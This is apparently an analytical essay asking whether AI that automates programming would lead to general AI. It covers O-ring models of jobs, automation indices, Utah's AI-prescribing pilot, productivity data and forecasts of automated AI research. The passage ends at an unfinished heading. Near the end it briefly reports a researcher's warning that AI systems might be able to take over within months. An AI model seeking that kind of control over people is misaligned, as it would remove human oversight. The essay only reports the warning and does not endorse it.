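### When one mistake spoils the result

The fifth premise has a different problem, which would remain even if every job were done at a computer. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because record cold had made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, too brittle to prevent a leak. The crew would have died even if every other part had worked perfectly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal. In an O-ring model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so a single failure can make the whole product worthless.

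Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

If a job takes *n* steps and AI gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole job right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
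| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would fail at almost two in three jobs of 20 steps. To complete nine in ten, it would have to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

If the AI checks each step and corrects four out of five of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises from 95 to 99 percent, and its success rate on the 20-step job more than doubles. Training agents to check their work, as in Mehta and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, could therefore matter more for whole jobs than for single tasks.

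In many jobs, a single mistake is also less likely to ruin the whole result than in a shuttle launch. A marketing plan with a typing error is still useful, and programmers regularly release software with bugs and fix them later. Imas lists programmers among the workers whose every task must succeed, but that is much less true for software that displays a company's lunch menu than for software that runs a pacemaker.

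An AI's average success rate on tasks doesn't show how many whole jobs it can do. Mertens and colleagues found that language models produced at least minimally acceptable work in 60 percent of cases, and work as good as an average employee's in 49.7 percent. If a job required five tasks and each had an independent 60 percent chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable only 8 percent of the time. But an average of 60 percent could also come from an AI that did every task in three jobs out of five and none in the other two, and that AI could do 60 percent of the jobs.

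### Measures that average over tasks

Many studies of which jobs AI might take over score each task in a job and then average the scores. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) takes roughly this approach, applying Moravec's paradox to 681 American occupations. Three language models rate each task, and the tasks most central to the job count double.

The index in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) gives each task the score of the action AI does worst, rather than the average across its actions. Suppose a task consists of writing four simple pieces of text, which AI can do perfectly, and one physical or legally dangerous action that AI can't take at all. The average score would be 0.8, which makes the task look mostly automated, but the index gives it zero. The index still averages over the tasks in an occupation, though, so an occupation could get a high score even if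 AI failed at one essential task.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that indices built from averages will overstate how many workers AI displaces when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. This is partly because, in their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time and can spend longer on the remaining tasks when a machine takes over some of them.

For example, suppose an accountant divides a 40-hour week equally between four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the work is the product of the four qualities. AI takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as the accountant did. The accountant now has 20 hours for each of the other two, so the quality of each doubles and the value of the work quadruples. If AI did its two tasks only half as well, the value would be the same as before.

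Real work rarely improves in proportion to the time spent on it, so the fourfold gain is exaggerated. But the example shows why automating half of a job can make the person who does the other half more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation. Patel speculated to Karpathy that wages might keep rising until AI did 99 percent of a job, then collapse when it could do the last 1 percent. If he is right, high pay in a profession would not mean that AI was far from being able to do the work.

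### Redesigning jobs around AI

Today's jobs were designed for people, and firms can redesign them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when they do. Its example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. The firm could have AI do one of these steps at a time, with the data scientist checking each result. Or it could have AI find the data, build the analysis and draft the report in what the paper calls a chain, with the data scientist checking only the report.

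A chain of steps is more likely to contain a mistake, but it needs less checking. Suppose each of the three middle steps takes three hours by hand, checking a result takes one hour and always reveals any mistake, and redoing failed work with AI takes no time.

| Who does the three steps | Hours of human work if AI gets each step right 90% of the time | Hours if AI gets each step right 50% of the time |
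|---|---|---|
| Person | 9 | 9 |
| AI, with a check after each step | 3.3 | 6 |
| AI, with a check only at the end | 1.4 | 8 |

With a 90 percent success rate per step, the whole chain succeeds only 73 percent of the time, as in the O-ring calculation. Checking only at the end is still by far the cheapest arrangement, because repeating a failed chain adds only another hour of checking. With a 50 percent success rate, checking each step is better. The better arrangement changes at about 58 percent, so a small improvement in AI around that point could lead a firm to reorganise the work, while a larger improvement elsewhere might not.

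AI can even take over steps in a chain that people do more efficiently. If the data scientist could build the analysis in half an hour, building it personally would still break the chain, so the data and the report would need separate checks. The total would be about 2.7 hours, compared with 1.4 if AI did everything.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use AI. The steps AI does tend to come one after another, and AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it. It does a smaller share of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered through a process. For part of the evidence, a language model put each occupation's tasks in order, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

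In jobs that mix physical and office work, the steps AI can do are often scattered. If a nurse examines a patient, writes a note, gives an injection and writes another note, the physical work prevents AI from doing a long chain of steps. For an insurance clerk who works at a screen all day, AI might be able to do a chain that lasts for hours.

Firms can also combine the remaining work from several jobs. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work of ten payroll clerks. Each clerk then has four hours of work left in a 40-hour week, which adds up to one full-time job. AI would have replaced nine clerks without being able to do any clerk's whole job. This would not work if all ten had to be available at the same time, or if each knew things about a department that were hard to pass on. Demirer and colleagues account for such costs of handing over work, which firms would have to weigh against the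 savings.

The O-ring argument therefore shows that the fifth premise is false as a general rule, but it is weaker evidence that jobs are safe than it seems. An AI that fails at one essential step can't do the whole job as it stands, but if people need to do only that step, a firm may need few of them. The failure therefore matters much less for how many people a firm employs than for whether AI is general.

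### Radiology

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, would be obsolete within five years. The number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, has since risen by 55 percent, according to *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*. Karpathy told Patel that AI had become very good at recognising what radiologists look for in images, but that their job was messy and had many parts, including dealing with patients.

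Hinton's mistake looks much like the one that the fifth premise can lead to. He saw a machine improving at the most visible task in a job and concluded that it would soon do the whole job. Someone who sees AI writing code and concludes that it can do software development may be making the same mistake, since developers also spend time finding out what people want.

But the comparison is limited because the systems Hinton had in mind only classified images, whereas a current model can also explain a scan to a patient or draft a letter to the surgeon. Hospitals may also have hired more radiologists because patients needed more scans. The extra hiring shows that good image recognition was not enough to make radiologists unnecessary, but not that a more general AI would fail at the rest of the job.

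Karpathy expects simpler jobs to be automated first, and suggests watching call centres. A call-centre worker repeats much the same short task all day, entirely at a computer, with little else to keep in mind. Even there, he expects AI to take about 80 percent of the calls at first and pass the rest to people, who would supervise perhaps five AIs each. He would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because companies might rehire some of the people they had let go.

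### Licences and liability

An AI may be able to do a job that the law doesn't allow it to do. Only certain professionals may prescribe medicine, for instance, however good a machine's advice is. Utah has begun to test an exception. In October 2026 the state started a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

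1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample of the prescriptions each week.

The AI does a small part of a dermatologist's job. It uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That is the company's own figure, and doctors sometimes disagree with each other too.

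The AI could move from the first stage to the second, and prescribe without prior approval, without having improved at all, because the state would have more evidence about it. Similarly, a medical student doesn't become a better doctor on the day they get a licence. Laws of this kind limit what AI is allowed to do, so they are not evidence that it lacks an ability.

Responsibility for mistakes is harder to separate from the job, because people pay professionals partly to answer for the result. If a prescription harms a patient, someone has to compensate them. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. So the company is responsible, much as a carmaker is for faulty brakes, and the AI doesn't need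 to be a legal person.

Catalini and colleagues expect this to become a separate business, with companies charging for a promise to pay if an AI's work goes wrong. They argue that once AI makes most work cheap, people who can check it and take responsibility for it will be scarce. They also worry that the number of such people will shrink, because experts usually learn by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI may do that work instead.

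Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The pilot might need permission from the federal regulator of medical devices, and federal law might allow only licensed people to prescribe. The answers to these legal questions will affect how fast AI spreads in medicine, but they aren't evidence of how well it treats acne.

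Some customers also want a person to do the work. Computers have been better than the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still pay to watch human champions, and hardly anyone follows matches between machines. A parent may want a human teacher for a child even if an AI gets better exam results. Whether AI can do the job depends partly on how the job is defined. An AI might teach algebra well, but getting better at algebra wouldn't enable it to do a job that includes being an adult the child looks up to.

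### Ability and adoption

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) distinguish four things that people often confuse: what AI could do, what it can do with tools companies have built, what workers use it for, and what workers have handed over to it. To measure the last of these, the researchers collected about 888,000 descriptions of agent "skills", which are instructions users write so that an agent can repeat a certain kind of work. They compared these with the tasks that make up 748 occupations.

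Better-paid occupations matched the skills more closely among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that require at least a master's degree. Differences in what AI can do did not fully explain the weaker match. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of this work may be hard to specify in advance, or that senior professionals have enough control over their work to decide when to write it down for a machine.

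These explanations have opposite implications for the argument from software. AI may lack an ability the job requires if nobody can specify the work in advance, but it might already be able to do the work if professionals simply prefer not to hand it over. The data don't show which explanation is right, and because they come from GitHub, where programmers share their work, they probably miss much of what surgeons and judges do with AI.

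Adoption can lag behind ability for years, so the fact that people still do a job is weak evidence that AI can't do it. Wide adoption is better evidence that AI can do the job, but not proof, because firms may adopt a tool that makes mistakes if it is cheap enough.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116.

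The 69-year gap is hard to justify. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would adopt, and both excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, so licences and customers' preferences can't explain the gap. If machines could do every task, including planning and coordinating the others, very little of an occupation would be left for them to fail at.

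The answers may differ because the researchers saw occupations as more than collections of tasks, or because the wording made them think of different examples. "Every task" may suggest writing an essay or folding laundry, while "every occupation" may suggest whichever job seems hardest to automate. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice or resolve the conflict.

The forecasts were also unstable. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, 13 and 48 years later than in the 2023 survey. The 2023 answers came two years before coding agents began to work. They are now more useful as a record of how experts thought about tasks and jobs than as a forecast.

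### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a reason to think that AI's effect on economic growth could be hard to see, even if AI can do a great deal. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea behind the O-ring to the whole economy, where tasks that nobody can automate act as weak links. For example, a computer can solve a set of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations to solve.

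Jones and Tonetti use a formula for this. In a simplified form, where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* compared with today and *aᵢ* is its share of the economy, total output compared with today is

*Y* = (Σ *aᵢYᵢ*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. If AI then made a share *a* of all work unlimited and free, and the amount of other work stayed the same, output would become

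(1 − *a*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

times as large as today.

| Work that becomes unlimited | Rise in output if σ = 0.5 | Rise in output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 900% | 78% |

On these assumptions, unlimited free software would therefore make the economy at most about 2 percent larger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's own illustration, in which output would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and such labour made up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

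These numbers depend heavily on σ, and they leave out people who change jobs. If AI did half of all work, the people who used to do it could move to the other half. If that doubled how much of the remaining work got done, output would double on top of the rise in the table. But a lawyer can't become a surgeon in a year, and some scarce things, such as land, don't increase when people change jobs.

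Some historical evidence supports the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the growth in American business efficiency between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved without taking over new tasks. If this is right, making AI ever better at programming would matter less to the economy than enabling it to do other work.

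Growth forecasts vary widely. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues past patterns and economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 percent by then, expecting automation to come sooner.

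Because of weak links, slow growth is poor evidence against general AI in the narrower sense. Even if AI could do every job at a computer, output might rise by less than a fifth if σ were low.

### Employment and productivity so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four economists at the US Federal Reserve (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to June 2026 and concluded that AI's effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed. They found evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but they think most of the change is still to come. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

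AI has changed software development more than any other profession, so one would expect it to affect developers' jobs first. Yet Chen and Stratton found no measurable change in employment after firms adopted AI coding tools, although they could not rule out a moderate fall among engineers. This fits Amodei's view that AI could do all of today's software tasks before demand for engineers fell.

An effect limited to beginners would fit the idea that AI takes over tasks before jobs. Junior staff often get small, well-defined pieces of work that someone else checks, and AI does this kind of work best. It would also be an early sign of the problem Catalini and colleagues describe, in which too few beginners become experts. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns against reading much into any early finding. The effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to show up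 in the data, because businesses first had to change how they worked.

Productivity has risen, but economists disagree about why. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, reports that output per hour of work grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995 to 2004 boom. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts recent growth at roughly 2.5 percent. In February 2026 a Stanford AI expert saw this as the start of a liftoff (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). On this view, firms spend the first years after a new technology arrives reorganising, and the benefits appear later.

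CSIS disagrees. When demand is strong, firms use their workers and machines more intensively, which raises output per hour without better technology. After adjusting for this, CSIS found no technology boom. Carollo and colleagues also note that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread.

Total factor productivity, a broader measure, supports the same conclusion. It measures how much output a country gets from its labour, machines and other inputs combined. If a firm gives each worker a second machine, output per hour may rise even though the firm uses its resources no more efficiently. Fortune (2026) reported in May that output per hour had risen solidly while total factor productivity had hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic. The same gap appeared early in the 1990s internet boom, so it doesn't rule out later benefits.

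In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman says he believes that AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He finds clearer effects from companies' spending on AI. Building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small for such a large boom because companies import most of the equipment. These gains would have appeared even if the data centres had done no useful work, because they come from the spending itself.

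## Whether automated programming would lead to general AI through AI research

An AI that could only program might still lead to general AI within a few years if AI companies used it to speed up their own research. This is the causal reading of the argument from software, and AI's weak results in other occupations are little evidence against it. It requires both that automating programming would make AI research much faster and that faster research would soon produce systems with the abilities other jobs require.

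The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed forecasts of this process. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. In the model's three stages, AI first automates an AI company's coding, then its research decisions, and then improves itself until it outperforms experts in almost every field. The forecasters run the model's equations many times with different values, some based on data and the rest on intuition, to get a range of dates.

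### Automating an AI company's code

The first stage ends when the leading AI company has an Automated Coder, meaning that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder could be narrower than the AI in the original argument, which does 90 percent of software development, because it only has to write one company's code and doesn't need to learn about other fields, such as hospital payroll. It could also be better at the programming it does, because it has to do nearly all of that company's coding.

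In December 2025 the forecasters estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons until they were long enough, but nobody knows how long they need to be. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a year of human work. His colleague Eli Lifland thought the tasks would have to take 125 years, as he explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project. They disagreed partly about how to count the time when many people work on a task at once. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by only 14 months, because in the model time horizons grow so quickly.

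Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which they prefer. In the simplest version, they subtract 1 from the uplift, which leaves only the extra speed that AI provides, and assume that this extra speed doubles every *d* months. If the uplift is *u* today and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, it will arrive in

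*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift, for which the evidence is poor.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder if the extra speed doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
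|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (the top of METR's range) | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff's estimate) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The threshold matters less, because raising it from 20 to the full model's 32 would add only three and a half months at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. He was struck by the agreement and became somewhat more confident, but he had chosen the values for all three methods himself. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

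### Automating research decisions

Besides writing code, AI research requires choosing which questions to pursue, deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human AI researchers unnecessary.

Taste matters so much in the model because experiments need computing power, and faster programming doesn't supply any. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a week and one idea in 50 is useful, so it makes two discoveries a week. An Automated Coder might prepare 1,000 experiments, but the company's computers could still run only 100. If the company picked those at random, it would still make two discoveries. If an AI could recognise promising ideas well enough that one in ten experiments succeeded, the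 company would make ten discoveries with the same computers.

The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research despite the shortage of computing power, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves. Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree most about the speed of improvement, which Kokotajlo set at 3.0 on the model's scale and Lifland at 2.1. When Lifland put his figure into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) grew from 1 year to 1.75 years.

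Some evidence suggests that AI already has good research taste. Halstead cited preliminary results from a test of research taste that P-Zero Research was preparing, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. Lifland raised his estimate to 2.3 partly because of this work. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, where one would expect AI to do best.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. So even inside AI companies, much of the work is harder for AI than the easily checked software tasks on which it does best.

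### From AI research to every other field

The last stage leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would be general AI in the sense that excludes physical work. By then AI does all the research, so each improvement in AI also improves the AI doing the research. But the easiest discoveries come first, and later ones take more effort.

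The balance between these effects determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI's speed-up of AI research takes *T* months to double, and each doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *bⁿ*)/(1 − *b*) months

If *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The table assumes that the first takes six months.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last (*b*) | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
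|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 13 years |

The forecasters' earlier model for *AI 2027* used a figure of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the typical figure was 1.2 when only research taste improved, and 38 percent of simulations had a figure below 1. Small differences in how fast ideas get harder to find therefore determine whether there is an explosion lasting months or progress that takes over a decade. Extra computing power would shorten these times.

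This calculation covers only research ability. To forecast when AI could match the best lawyers or architects, the forecasters have to convert skill at AI research into skill at everything else, and the AI Futures Project describes its conversion as "very rough". The model also assumes that the supply of useful data grows in proportion to improvements in algorithms. Lifland thinks including data separately would probably push his dates back, and he moved his own forecast later partly for this reason.

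The causal reading depends on this conversion more than on any other part of the model. An explosion in AI research ability would not make the argument's conclusion true if the resulting systems were still poor at social work or product design.

### How long the gap might be

The forecasters publish dates that combine the model's results with their own judgement. The table gives the dates by which they saw a 50 percent chance of each milestone. The earlier figures for Top-Expert-Dominating AI come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

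| Forecaster and date | Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | About 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 to January 2026 | Mid-2032 | January 2035 | About 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | November 2027 | Around the start of 2029 | A little over 1 year |
| Lifland, August 2026 | January 2030 | Around 2033 | About 3 years |

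Halstead, who made his first forecast in August, put the Automated Coder at January 2029. In August, all the forecasters assumed that progress would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had not made this assumption clear before, and some forecasters had assumed it while others had not thought much about it.

The ranges around these single dates are wide. In August Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland was also unsure how long after an Automated Coder superintelligence would arrive. In December he had given a 30 percent chance that it would take no more than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take no more than three.

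Small changes to a forecasting model can matter as much as new evidence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable parameters and that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's own model has eight adjustable parameters and predicts that 99 percent of AI research will be automated around 2032.

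The forecasters' views have also moved back and forth. Kokotajlo expected general AI by 2027 for most of the period from late 2022 to early 2025, then gradually pushed his estimate to the end of 2030, and by August 2026 had moved it most of the way back. Updating on evidence is reasonable, but swings of several years suggest that a forecast from any one month deserves limited trust.

### The forecasts of November 2026

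The August dates were outdated within three months, because METR published a report on Anthropic in early November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used an index that combines Anthropic's models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index's growth rate had increased about 1.9 times, from roughly 15 points a year to 29. With other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

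METR put AI's share of the extra speed by October 2026 at about 80 percent, but stressed that this was a guess. A factor of 1 means no extra speed, so AI contributed 80 percent of the extra 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. METR judged that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

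The factor of 1.7 measures how much faster the models improve. Engineers would normally have to work more than 1.7 times as fast to achieve this, because they would still share the same computers.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward sharply. All six now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest of the six, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher about a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

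They estimated the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste linearly gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in February 2027. Adding an estimate for May 2026 made the dates later.

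Those simulations were rare. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model's estimated chance of so large an acceleration by November was less than 4 percent. This underestimate is a good reason to expect faster progress than the model predicted, but it also shows that the model was wrong about something important, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what. That makes its predictions about what happens two stages later doubtful.

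Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more basic objection. METR's report on whether AI is automating AI research contains no evidence about whether a superhuman researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else. People who expect a long wait usually dispute that step, arguing that companies will run short of data from other fields, so the report does not weaken their argument. This objection seems correct. For the causal reading, it means that the report strengthens the claim that automated programming speeds up AI research, but not the claim that this research soon produces general AI.

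METR's measure is also weighted toward the kind of work AI already does well. According to 凤凰网, most of the tests in the index have a clear goal and a result that a company can verify. One would expect rapid gains on such tests if AI were getting better at software and mathematics while its other abilities lagged behind.

Still, the report persuaded some people who had been cautious. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Patel, who doubted in 2025 that models were close to doing ordinary office tasks, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

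### Computing power and diminishing returns

A shortage of computing power could soon stop automated programming from speeding up research. The forecasters accept this, and part of the delay they added to their forecast in December 2025 came from counting experiments as well as labour. They also corrected the *AI 2027* model's mistaken assumption that discoveries never get harder to make, which implied that doubling research effort would double the speed of progress for ever.

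In August they added another source of delay. Even if AI invents a better training method overnight, the method is useful only after a company has taken the time to train a new model with it. Including this delay made very fast progress less likely. To allow for unforeseen delays, Halstead also gave a 25 percent chance that the step from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI must take at least six months.

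Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's essay on automating software engineering, goes further. He thinks a software singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster through better software alone, is unlikely. In his view, automating software engineering would matter for about the same reason as automating any other well-paid profession. It would have no extremely large benefits beyond the value of the work itself, which accounts for a significant and growing share of office workers' pay. Barnett was answering critics who accused Mechanize of recklessly speeding up AI, so he had a reason to play down the danger, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

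One reply is that an AI company with unlimited researchers could move to problems that need more thought and fewer experiments. Another is that AI could help design chips and build factories, which would relieve the shortage of computing power, though more slowly than a change in software. Lifland shortened his estimate of the time between automated coding and superintelligence partly for these reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further.

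METR's finding is the best evidence against Barnett so far, since it suggests that AI already speeds up AI research appreciably. But it doesn't refute him, because a bottleneck that begins when AI makes research five times as fast would not be visible at 1.7 times. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used to train models. If Anthropic's researchers could run more experiments, AI caused less of the acceleration, which would then depend on buying more chips.

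### Reed's argument about practice

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he raises a different problem that unlimited computers would not solve. He thinks AI becomes good only at what it can practise, and that most problems to practise on come from slow contact with the world. An AI improving itself inside a data centre could measure its progress only with the company's own tests.

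He calls the likely result a Goodhart Singularity, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Scores would rise quickly while ability outside the laboratory improved much less. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has the data to tell which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Without such data, an automated researcher could invent a thousand ways to train an AI to design drones but couldn't tell which worked.

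One reply is that AI research could produce models that learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed doubts this because much of the past improvement seems to have come from better data rather than better algorithms. He also points out that efficient learning doesn't help when there are no examples to learn from.

That holds only while the AI stays inside the company. A more promising reply is therefore that AI could learn at work. If it learned as quickly as a new employee, it might master a job soon after starting it. Reed answers that the company would first have to develop a good method for learning at work, and that it could not compare methods without a wide range of real problems to try them on. He notes that evolution had such a range when it produced human learning.

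This is the weakest part of his case. A company could measure how fast a model learns without data from every profession, by testing it on things it has never seen, such as a newly invented board game or an unfamiliar programming language. Such tests would miss some of what makes jobs hard, including clients who don't know what they want. But a method that worked on many unfamiliar subjects would have a good chance of working on insurance claims too.

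AI companies also already have millions of people using their agents for real work. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that learning from all of these agents together might make up for models needing so many examples. A model could learn from the work of 100,000 copies of itself, far more experience than a person gets in one career. Reed allows for this, but says companies would have to persuade customers to share their data. Law firms and hospitals often have good reasons to refuse.

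Companies could instead use simulations for practice. Reed objects that a simulation can contain only what its makers already know. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how much customers will pay for a new product, because the customers haven't decided yet. He compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he plans his strategy for weeks, only to find that within about five minutes the game bears almost no relation to his plan.

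This problem is more serious for some jobs than others. Tax rules are published before anyone fills in a return, so a company could build realistic practice for tax advisers from those rules and invented clients. It could do much less for someone launching a new product or negotiating a ceasefire, whose success depends on decisions that other people have yet to make. Reed's argument therefore gives good reason to expect some jobs to remain hard to automate, but not most office work.

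It also doesn't show that the wait would be long. The minimum wait is the number of rounds of feedback a system needs multiplied by the length of each round. Suppose an AI handles disputed insurance claims that each take three months to settle, and it needs to learn from four rounds of results. That would take a year even if a million copies worked at once. An AI that advised on pensions might need decades to see how its advice turned out, but human advisers become competent without waiting that long. They rely on general knowledge and the judgement of experienced colleagues, and AI could do the same.

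Reed doesn't expect the world to look normal in 50 years. He expects general AI to arrive through use in one industry after another, perhaps with AI companies running businesses themselves to get the experience. If he is right, automated programming would still contribute to general AI, but how quickly it arrived would depend in large part on employers and customers.

### What the causal reading gives up

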